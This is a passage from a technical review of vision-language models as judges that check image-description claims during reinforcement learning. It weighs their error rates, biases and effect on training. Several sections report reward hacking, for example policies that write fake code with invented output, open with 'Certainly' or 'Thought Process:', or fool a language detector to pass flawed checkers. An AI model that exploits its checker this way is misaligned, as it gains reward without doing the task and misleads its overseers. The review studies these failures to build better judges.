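The detector finds most of the false claims, but it is less accurate overall than a judge that finds none. More than half of the claims it rejects would be true, because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one.

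Recent models can be just as lopsided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, asked models to judge from a series of frames whether a task in a simple grid world had succeeded. Each success was paired with a failure in which one change to the world made the same actions fail. GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the real successes, and it got almost every failure right because it rejected almost everything. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of the successes but never judged both halves of a pair correctly.

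GPT-4o also accepted more of the successes when it received the frames as separate images (78%) than when they were combined into one picture (28%). The percentages suggest only about 18 successes, and grid worlds have little in common with photographs. But the test shows why a judge needs separate scores for true and false cases.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

For FaithScore, Jing and colleagues had three annotators label facts from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They kept the 1,380 facts that all three had labelled, took the majority verdict and tested seven models as judges.

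| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 85.1% |
| mPLUG | 84.4% |
| BLIP-2, larger version | 82.8% |
| OFA | 82.4% |
| OFA, fine-tuned for this kind of checking | 79.4% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 78.0% |
| LLaVA | 67.2% |

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the table is mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't show how many of the facts were true. On a similar set of questions, FaithScore rated 84% of LLaVA's facts and 81% of InstructBLIP's as correct. If the shares were similar here, a judge that accepted every fact would have scored roughly 80%. The best judges would then be only slightly better, and LLaVA considerably worse.

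In the more recent *ClaimDiff-RL*, three human experts checked about 300 labels that Gemini 3 Pro had given to roughly 100 captions and found 87% of the labels correct. Given the sample size, the true figure is probably between 83% and 91%.

The labels covered false claims and omissions together and appear to include only errors that Gemini had reported. If so, the 87% corresponds to the share of rejected claims that are false (the last column of the first table), not to the hit rate. A judge that reports ten errors, nine of them real, would score 90% in such an audit whether the captions contained ten errors or thirty.

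Another of the team's experiments suggests that Gemini misses many errors. Normally, Gemini compared each caption with one written by a person, then checked the differences against the image. For one of the trained models, it reported 1.52 false claims per caption this way, but only 0.97 without the human caption. The number of captions with at least one reported false claim fell from 111 to 77 out of 160. If most of the additional reports were correct, Gemini missed at least a third of the false claims when it had no human caption. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the missing caption may not explain the whole drop. But in the version without the human caption, Gemini had to split the model's caption into claims and check each one against the image, as judges do in many training methods.

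### How far two strong judges agree

*ClaimDiff-RL* also had GPT-5.2 count the errors in the same 480 captions, which came from three models. The rank correlation between the two judges' counts was 0.537 for false claims and 0.334 for omissions, where 1 means both judges put the captions in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Without the human captions, the correlation fell to 0.377 and 0.284.

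The agreement is positive but modest. Low correlations are partly expected when most captions contain only one or two errors, because a single different verdict can then move a caption far up or down the ranking. Agreement also does not prove accuracy, since two judges can misread the same clock in the same way. But when two judges count different numbers of false claims in a caption, at least one of them must be wrong.

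The judges agreed less on captions from the trained models. For false claims, the correlation was 0.651 on captions from the model before reinforcement learning, and 0.452 and 0.459 on captions from the two models trained with claim-based rewards. The team's explanation is that training removed the obvious errors and left subtler ones. The correlation could also have fallen because the number of errors varied less, or because the models had learned to make mistakes that Gemini overlooks. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations. Whichever is right, an audit of a judge on captions from before reinforcement learning may overstate how well it will do later in training.

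The choice of judge matters even more because the team used Gemini at every stage, from writing the fine-tuning captions to counting errors in the evaluation. Suppose Gemini misreads a clock showing 10:10 as 11:20. The policy may learn this mistake from Gemini's captions. During training, the policy's caption and Gemini's reference caption would both give 11:20, so there would be no difference to check. In the evaluation, the human caption would give 10:10, and Gemini would detect the contradiction. But when it checked the image, it would misread the clock again and count the policy's claim as correct.

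### Counts, positions and text

The 87% accuracy figure also isn't broken down by type of claim, so it doesn't show how accuracy differs between types. Gemini's own captions give a rough idea of what it sees well. On the Capability benchmark, it had an F1 score of 96.8 for text in the image, 83.3 for objects and 72.8 for colours. It did worse on spatial relations and worst on the number of objects, with a score below 50. These scores also count omissions, so they do not measure how well Gemini checks claims, and checking "two pans" may be easier than counting pans unprompted. Still, Gemini often gets numbers wrong in its own captions, which makes its checks of numbers in other captions doubtful.

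A model that checks one type of claim well may not check another type well. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested models on images of biological specimens. Scores on seven spatial tasks correlated at 0.703 with each other, but only at 0.366 with scores on reading specimen labels. A judge that can read the label on a jar may therefore fail to tell whether the jar is to the left of the stove.

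The same tests show how a weak model can produce plausible answers without seeing the relevant detail. Two models gave the same direction every time they were asked for the relative position of beetles in a tray, with eight directions to choose from. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, got only 16.1% of the informative characters on the labels right, below the benchmark's floor of 34.9%. The study concludes that the model had read nothing. Current models are much better, but a benchmark for judges should include the same kind of control.

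### Judging without the image

A judge can also reach a verdict without making much use of the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this with pairs of whole answers to a question about an image. The judge had to choose the better answer, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the human preference. They then repeated the test without the image. The difference is what they call the image reliance score:

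$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without the image}.$$

The table shows four of the judges on two benchmarks. Accuracy is in percent and the score is in percentage points.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | IRS | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 2.5 |
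| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 2.5 |

Removing the image never lowered a judge's accuracy by more than about four points, and LLaVA 1.6 did slightly better without it on one benchmark. Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges are nearly blind to the images, which goes a little too far. A low score shows that the image does little to make the verdicts more accurate, but the judge may still be using it, because the score measures only the net effect. For example, if a judge gets 65 of 100 pairs right without the image, and the image corrects 12 wrong choices but makes 10 correct ones wrong, the judge gets 67 right. The score is then only 2, although the image changed 22 choices.

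#### A preference for the more informative answer

The judges instead relied mostly on how informative an answer was, meaning how much explanation, context and detail it contained. In one example, a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first says that the name is not visible. The second gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, although the inscription does not exist. When asked for the name directly, the same model correctly replies that the image does not show it.

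To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They defined a judge's informativeness bias as its accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where the more informative answer was better and 26.3% of pairs where it was not, a bias of 59 points. On the same benchmark, the bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60.2 for LLaVA 1.6 34B.

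The benchmark's overall score hides this weakness because the more informative answer is the better one in 68% of pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3%, or about 66%. If both kinds of pairs were equally common, it would be about 56%. Zou and colleagues found the same for other judges, which scored around 55% on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%.

Length explains part of the preference, since informative answers tend to be longer. But among pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points, down from 59.0. The instructions probably contribute too. Typical judging prompts ask for helpfulness, depth and level of detail as well as accuracy, and a judge can assess all of these except accuracy from the text alone.

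Without the image, the bias grew by up to 18.6 points, and seeing the image helped the judges more on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong. They seem to use visual evidence but give it too little weight when a more detailed answer contradicts it.

### Scores for answers about the wrong image

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested judges that score one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. Their 1,804 test cases come from 29 existing benchmarks. If the researchers replace the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture, a careful judge should lower its score sharply. They measure this with

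$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\right],$$

where y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change. If an answer gets 9 points with its own image and 7 with a black one, the value is 2/8 = 0.25. A value of 1 means that the judge always drops to the lowest score.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
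| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges tested | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Almost all of the 26 models lowered their scores when an answer did not fit the question, but many barely did so when it did not fit the image. GPT-5.1 would lower a score of 9 by only about 1.5 points on average if the image were black. The models differed too much to conclude that AI judges in general ignore images. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge used in *ClaimDiff-RL*, did best on black images and nearly best on unrelated ones.

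Requiring a judge to give a score when the image is black may seem unfair, since there is nothing to check, so Lee and colleagues let three of the judges decline. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases and Qwen3-VL 8B in 26%. In the remaining cases, both still lowered their scores too little when the image or the question was missing.

Larger models were not consistently better. Reasoning before the verdict usually helped. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's value for black images from 0.54 to 0.68, but lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's from 0.34 to 0.18. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL 8B improved moderately as judges when told to inspect the image, the question and the answer separately.

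The judges' scores were also somewhat unstable. Altering an image without changing its content moved them by an average of 16.5% of the largest possible change, or a little over one point for an answer with 8 points.

Even a perfect result on this test would not show that a judge can check detailed descriptions, because noticing that the picture shows a beach instead of a kitchen is much easier than noticing that the kitchen has one pan instead of two.

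### What these tests imply for single claims

Both studies tested judgements of whole answers, and there are good reasons to expect better results with single claims. A judge checking whether a name is inscribed on the bench is not comparing two answers, so it cannot favour one for being vaguer or more detailed. The prompt can also leave out helpfulness and depth, so that the judge assesses only whether the claim is true.

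LLaVA 1.6 34B gained nothing from the image on one of Zou and colleagues' benchmarks. The same model, under the name LLaVA-NeXT 34B, served as a judge in RLAIF-V, where its preferences were far more accurate when it checked claims separately. Its poor results on whole answers are therefore weak evidence of how well it checks individual claims.

In the park example, the model could detect that the name was not visible but did not use this information when comparing answers. Zou and colleagues report that this happened often and give further examples. But when GPT-4o first answered the question itself and then compared the two answers with its own, its accuracy on pairs with a misleadingly informative answer rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. BIRCH, a more elaborate method by the same team, helped more.

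None of this shows that judges see fine detail. A model only has to notice that there is no readable name to answer the park question correctly, while checking the time in the kitchen description requires finding the clock and reading its hands. Asking separate questions removes the distraction of a more detailed answer, but it does not improve a model's ability to read a small clock or count objects.

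The idea behind the image reliance score would also work for single claims. A judge could check each claim with and without the photograph. It would probably accept "There is a table in the room" either way, because most kitchens have one, so its verdict would not show that it had used the photograph. On claims that are plausible but false, such as "There is a cat under the table", a useful judge should be much more accurate with the photograph than without it. A policy with the same language prior is also most likely to generate these claims.

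### Influence from text in the prompt

A judge reads text along with the image, and the text can affect what it reports seeing. The claim itself suggests an answer, and some methods add a reference caption or the rest of the description. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this effect with 499 pictures of unusual scenes. Each came with a question whose obvious answer was wrong and a false sentence supporting that answer. A comparable case would be a picture of a kitchen clock with its numbers in reverse order, with a caption describing an ordinary clock.

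The table shows the share of correct answers in three conditions. In the third, the model first described the image without seeing the false sentence. It then answered in a second call, based on the description and the sentence.

| Model | Image only | Image and false sentence | Description first, false sentence later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
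| Qwen3-VL 235B, with reasoning | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, without reasoning | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |

GPT-5.1 almost always agreed with the false sentence or gave another wrong answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to prioritize the image. The other five models did better with the image and the false sentence than with the image alone. This may be because the prompt with the sentence included that instruction, or because even a false sentence can direct a model to the relevant part of the scene.

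A cleaner comparison uses two steps in both conditions and changes only whether the model sees the sentence while describing the image. Hiding the sentence raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 63.7% to 84.2% and Gemini's from 81.8% to 86.4%, but lowered Kimi's from 64.0% to 58.8%.

The source of the text also mattered. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 68.0% of the questions correctly with the image and sentence together. Lai and Huang chose cases meant to provoke conflict, but errors were also common with ordinary images. On 499 of these, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 64.0% without any text to 39.1% with a false sentence.

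This is a reason to limit what the judge reads when it checks a claim. RLAIF-V asks one question at a time, so a false claim about the pans cannot affect the verdict on the clock. In *Painting with Words*, the judge also reads the other claims and a reference caption, and any mistakes in them can affect its verdict. Even a single question such as "Does the clock read 11:20?" suggests a time. Asking "What time does the clock show?" would avoid this, but the judge would then have to work out the time itself.

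## What a judge's mistakes do to training

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a policy well, as long as it rejects false claims more often than true ones. A simple model shows why. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the judge has the same hit rate h and the same false-alarm rate a for every claim, and that its mistakes are independent. In a description with T true and F false claims, N in total, the judge rejects on average

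$$aT + hF = aN + (h-a)F$$

claims. If two descriptions have the same number of claims, only the term (h − a)F separates them, so the strength of the training signal is proportional to h − a.

If one description has two false claims out of 20 and another has four, a judge with h = 0.6 and a = 0.1 rejects on average 3.0 claims in the better description and 4.0 in the worse one. Chance often erases or reverses this small difference. The better description gets fewer rejections in 60% of cases and more in 24%, and the rest are ties. Ties produce no preference pair, and in the remaining cases the judge prefers the better description about 72% of the time.

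Most of this noise comes from the true claims, because there are so many of them. With h = 0.55 and a = 0.05, the average difference is still one rejection, but the judge now picks the right description 76% of the time.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for recent models. The judges saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. In some tests, the answer came with a short explanation supporting it. The last column below shows the model's results with the average rates, for two and four errors.

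| Questions | h | a | h − a | Right description preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, 12 judges | 73.0% | 13.7% | 0.59 | 73% |
| The same, with explanations | 57.5% | 4.0% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Medical images, charts and questions that provoke hallucination, 14 judges | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.19 | 56% |
| The same, with explanations | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.17 | 57% |

The explanations made judges accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. In the model, this slightly improves the ranking of descriptions, because judges add less noise when they reject fewer true claims. But more false claims also go unpenalized, which matters if judges always miss the same ones.

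Individual judges varied widely around these averages. On everyday scenes, h − a was 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.33 for the small Gemma 3 4B. On the harder questions, it was 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected 28.1% of the wrong answers and 22.6% of the correct ones.

### Can splitting rescue a judge that sees poorly?

The case for claim-level feedback assumes that a weak judge can answer small questions reliably, and that many small verdicts add up to a good one. Both assumptions can hold if the judge can see some of what the claims describe. RLAIF-V's judge produced much better preferences from separate claims than from whole answers, so it must have had information that was missing from its overall scores. Adding up more verdicts also helps. If each of the 20 claims is split into four, with the shares of false claims and the judge's rates unchanged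 (h = 0.6, a = 0.1), the right description wins about 85% of the untied pairs instead of 72%.

This gain depends on the judge's mistakes being independent. A judge that wrongly detects a cat will probably accept "There is a cat", "The cat is asleep" and "The cat is under the table", so splitting the sentence into claims repeats one mistake three times.

If h equals a, the formula above reduces to aN, so the number of rejections depends on how many claims the description makes but not on how many are false. When two descriptions have the same number of claims, the judge is right half the time, whether they have 20 claims or 80. Otherwise it favours the one with fewer claims, which trains the policy to make fewer claims. Splitting cannot supply information the judge does not have. It helps only if it raises h above a, for instance because the simpler question directs the judge to a detail it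 can see.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same rule for GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 for whole answers. A judge accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − a and a wrong one with probability 1 − h, so the difference is again h − a. After GRPO's normalization, the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is

$$\frac{h-a}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If h is greater than a, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If the two are equal, training drifts without direction, and if h is smaller than a, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the predicted turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards.

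In their theory, noise affects only how fast the policy learns, not how good it eventually becomes. But real training runs end after a fixed budget and usually keep the policy close to its starting point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies mostly about text, reports that random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in one set of experiments, depending on the model. In another set, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong, although h − a was still 0.4. A positive h − a is therefore necessary but does not guarantee that training will succeed.

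### A judge that cannot see

A judge that receives no usable information from the image may still reject false claims more often than true ones. It can use its language prior to reject claims that sound unlikely, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, and many of these will be false. The judge may therefore appear to be using the image.

Suppose such a judge rejects 10% of plausible claims and 80% of implausible ones, whether or not they are true. Its rates then depend entirely on the mix of claims:

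| Situation | Implausible share of true claims | Implausible share of false claims | a | h | h − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, many absurd errors | 10% | 40% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary photograph, mostly plausible errors | 10% | 5% | 0.17 | 0.135 | −0.035 |
| Unusual photograph, mostly plausible errors | 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.135 | −0.315 |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern does not depend on them. For this judge, h − a is 0.7 times the difference between the two shares, so its feedback helps only where false claims are less plausible than true ones. The judge could be useful against a policy that writes nonsense, but typical hallucinations are plausible because they come from the policy's own language prior. A blind judge would accept a cat under the kitchen table, for example.

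On unusual images, the feedback penalizes true claims and rewards false ones. If a photograph shows a horse in a kitchen, the judge rejects the true claim that there is a horse and accepts a false one that there is a cat. A policy trained on such verdicts learns to describe typical kitchens instead of the one in the image. This may be hard to notice, because most test images are ordinary.

Current judges do use the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition. But a judge can use the image for most claims, such as whether there are cats in it, and still fall back on its prior for details it cannot make out, such as the hands of a clock. Lai and Huang's results on pictures of unusual scenes suggest that even strong models often fall back on what is typical.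 We should therefore compare h with a for each kind of claim, not on average.

### Random mistakes mostly slow training down

Whether a judge's mistakes average out depends on what causes them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, for a given true verdict, it does not depend on the question or the answer. For example, a judge might have a one-in-ten chance of rejecting any true claim. A systematic error depends on some property of the input, as when a judge always accepts the claim that a kitchen contains a cat, even when there is none. The policy can learn from systematic errors as consistently as from correct verdicts.

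The evidence on random errors is fairly reassuring. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied how often correct programs were rejected and wrong ones accepted during training on programming tasks. With both error rates at 5%, the best test score during training was 0.892. It was 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. Each setting had only one or two runs, and peak scores make an unstable run look better than it was, but the loss was clearly small until the verdicts became nearly useless.

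There is less evidence about preference training on images. *φ-DPO* (2026) tested a variant of DPO for models that learn several tasks in succession by adding artificial noise to multimodal preference pairs. One average score across the tasks fell from 75.7 to 74.4 as the noise rose to 15%. The variant limits how much any group of pairs can influence training, so ordinary DPO's score might fall further. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the reward margin between two answers to set the loss's tolerance for noise. Gupta and Joshi also report that multimodal models differ widely in how much label corruption they withstand.

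Experiments that compare real judges are less encouraging. In a text study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the policy, while judges at 81% or below left it worse than before training. If half of the answers were correct, an accuracy of 81% would mean that h − a was 0.62, which should be more than enough under the random model, so these judges' mistakes were probably not random. For image descriptions, Yu and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller judge. Training with the more accurate one again worked better, but both judges led the policy to mention fewer false objects.

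### Systematic mistakes teach the policy something false

Egashira and colleagues trained two small language models on arithmetic problems, where a program can always compute the true answer, and deliberately built systematic errors into the checker.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little lasting harm. In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the program that detected the language. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. They could recover because there was another way to give the right answer. A policy that describes images may not have one. If the judge always rejects the correct time on a clock, rewording it will not help, and the easiest way to avoid rejection is to leave the time out.

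Wrongly accepting false answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote fake code with invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker.

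To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of all answers that contain the rewarded pattern t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

S_t is the set of these answers, and A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give them. If C is positive, answers with the pattern tend to be better than average, and rewarding the pattern stops progress but doesn't reverse it. If C is negative and the pattern is already common, rewarding it makes the policy worse. A rare pattern with a negative C usually disappears before the policy can exploit it. Plausible invented details are a worrying case for image descriptions because they are common from the start, and descriptions that contain them are probably less accurate than average.

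Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that, like a judge that counts badly, accepted wrong answers close to the right number. Within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly everything, and progress stopped early. They then halved the range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, especially for one of the two models, probably because it pushed the answers in one direction. A judge that accepts "two pans" when there is one, but never accepts "no pans", might similarly teach a policy to exaggerate numbers, and its total error rate would not reveal this.

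The effect of an invented detail that the judge accepts also depends on the reward. RLAIF-V only subtracts points for rejected claims, so an invented cat that the judge accepts leaves the score unchanged, while a surprising but true claim that the judge rejects lowers it. Under precision, the accepted cat can raise the score, and under a reward for the number of claims it always does. Hallucinations that the judge misses may therefore persist under one reward and become more common under another.

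Natural judges have exploitable faults as well. Gupta and Joshi describe a text judge that tended to accept phrases typical of the beginning of a solution. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". The preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found is a less extreme fault, but a policy could exploit it by adding details whether or not they are in the picture.

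### The judge's hit rate falls during training

A judge's average hit rate also changes as the policy learns, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a set of descriptions contains five invented objects, which the judge rejects with probability 0.9, and five wrong numbers, which it rejects with probability 0.1. If training removes 90% of the invented objects and none of the wrong numbers, the judge's average hit rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

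| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented objects | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong numbers | 5 | 5 |
| All false claims | 10 | 5.5 |
| False claims that the judge rejects, on average | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| Average hit rate | 0.50 | 0.17 |

False claims have fallen by 81% as measured by the judge, but the true reduction is 45%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1, the judge rejects true and false numbers equally often, so training has not favored true numbers over false ones. Further training with the same judge will not remove the false numbers. The false alarms continue and now make up most of the rejections.

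Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a similar decline for text. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers rejected by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17%. The measurement did not involve training a policy against the judge, so it shows only that stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

Another study in the survey did follow training. Its judge checked medical answers against a list of separate criteria, much as claim-level methods check separate facts. The judge initially looked accurate, wrongly accepting 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejecting 6.8% of met ones when measured against a panel of stronger models. But as training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

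Tests with deliberately planted errors can therefore make a judge look better than it will be in training. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, judges rejected 84% of the answers a model deliberately got wrong on easy questions, but only 42.4% of its unintentional errors on harder ones. Question difficulty explains part of the gap. But the errors that matter most late in training are more like the unintentional ones, because a capable policy no longer makes easy mistakes.

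### How a policy can surpass its judge

A policy can become more accurate than its judge if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose the judge misses 40% of invented cats and rejects 10% of real ones, both at random. Over thousands of descriptions, it rejects mentions of invented cats at six times the rate of mentions of real ones. From this difference, the policy can learn to mention a cat only when it detects one, without copying the judge's misses, which follow no pattern it could learn.

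Such averaging probably helps explain how RLAIF-V's smaller model became more accurate than its judge, as does the fact that short questions are easier for a judge than long descriptions. The averaging works only if the judge rejects false claims of a given kind more often than true ones and the policy can distinguish the two cases in the image.

A policy that judges itself can meet both conditions for errors it makes only while writing long texts, but for errors of perception, the judge and the policy have the same weakness. Two of the judges in Cai and colleagues' data also wrote answers, which allows a small test of this. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of its own wrong answers, the lowest rate of all 14 judges, and 28.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 31.2% of its own wrong answers and 40.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's.

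Both models thus accepted their own errors more often. But their false-alarm rates also differed between the two sets, and h − a was only about three points lower for their own answers. With 50 to 96 wrong answers in each set, this difference could be due to chance. The low value of h − a is more troubling than the difference. It was only 0.11 when GPT-5.4 mini judged its own answers to these difficult questions.

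Letting a model vote among its own answers has similar limits. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the resulting rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority answer. Voting is less suited to image descriptions, where the same false objects often recur across answers. Even in mathematics, the rewards became unreliable in long runs. In one run, their accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

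### Blind spots that the policy and the judge share

A judge may still make the same mistakes as the model being trained, even if it is a different model. Many vision-language models use the same or a similar image encoder, and the language model can't easily recover what the encoder loses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) demonstrated this for CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, which most open models used at the time. The study searched for pairs of images that looked clearly different but that CLIP represented almost identically, requiring a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

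The researchers built the benchmark MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) from 150 such pairs. Each pair comes with a simple question, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both images. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Most of the models scored below 25% on pairs, which is what guessing would achieve. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better, and both were still far behind people.

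The study sorted the questions into nine types, including direction, number, position and text. LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP as their image encoder, tended to fail on the types where CLIP also did poorly, with correlations above 0.7.

These pairs show how a judge's hit rate h can equal its false-alarm rate a. Take the claim "The dog is facing left" and two photographs, one in which it is true and one in which it is false. If the encoder represents both identically, the judge must reject the claim with the same probability in both cases. Then h equals a, and the judge's verdicts carry no information about the dog's direction, however small the claim or careful the question. A policy with the same encoder likewise cannot describe the two photographs differently. RLAIF-V's smaller model and its judge both belong to the LLaVA family, which builds on CLIP, so they may well share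 some of these blind spots. In real pairs the two representations are only nearly identical, and a larger language model may use the small difference between them.

Encoders have improved since then, but not evenly. On a simplified version of the test for encoders alone, the original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs correctly, and the best newer encoder in the 2024 study 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine types, colour and the state of objects. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained encoders to preserve more visual detail. After retraining, one version of SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP, matched 7 of the 15 counting pairs correctly, up from 5.

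Complete models have advanced further. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests known weaknesses of multimodal models, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 on all three reported scores, but its lowest was still about 56. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 92.5% of the wrong answers about everyday scenes in Cai and colleagues' test. The failures of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often today's strongest judges misread an ordinary photograph, though this conclusion does not extend to smaller open judges.

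A panel of judges removes only the mistakes its members do not share. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which nine leading text judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, because they tended to be wrong about the same cases. Image judges with related encoders and overlapping training data may gain just as little from voting.

Shared blind spots can also stay hidden in the usual results, because object benchmarks test for objects, which judges probably recognize best. In the example with invented objects and wrong numbers, such a benchmark would show a 90% reduction, although more than half of the false claims would remain. Shared blind spots may partly explain why OmniLMM, after training on its own labels, rarely mentioned false objects but still made many other false statements. To find out, one would have to show it those other statements one at a time and count how many it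 accepts.

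## Giving the judge evidence beyond its own view of the image

A judge that misses the same details as the policy needs information from another source. Researchers have tried specialized vision tools, texts to compare the description with, the combined captions of several models, and prewritten questions about the image. Other methods train the judge to look more carefully or let it withhold claims it is unsure of.

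### Object detectors and close-ups

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) corrects finished responses without retraining the model that wrote them. It uses an object detector, a model that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each one. GPT-3.5 first lists the main objects in the response and writes questions about them. For the kitchen description, it might ask whether there is a cat, how many pans there are and what colour the apron is. Many of the questions are open, so they do not suggest an answer. The detector, Grounding DINO, answers the questions about existence and number, and the vision-language model BLIP-2 answers the rest. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the response to fit these answers and adds the coordinates of the boxes so readers can check the corrections.

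The table shows results for four models from 2023 on the hardest version of POPE. Half of its 300 questions are about absent objects that often occur with the objects in the image. A language prior would also suggest these absent objects.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Present objects recognized before | Present objects recognized after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% | 80.7% | 84.7% | 77.3% |
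| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% | 82.3% | 41.3% | 80.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Otter | 66.7% | 83.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

The four models perform very differently before correction and almost equally after it, so the final answers seem to come mainly from the detector. Relying on the detector helps a weak model a great deal, but it also limits a strong one to what the detector can find. For LLaVA, the correction removed 33 of 57 false "yes" answers and lost 11 of 127 correct ones. For claims that an object is present, the hit rate rose from 62% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 23%. A policy trained on such verdicts would invent fewer objects, but the training would also encourage it to leave out real ones that the detector tends to miss.

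SENTINEL, from 2025, reduces this risk by using two detectors and ignoring any object they disagree on. But neither method gives the judge a better view of the clock. A detector can find the clock without reading it, and Woodpecker relies on BLIP-2 to read the time, which BLIP-2 can misread like any other vision-language model.

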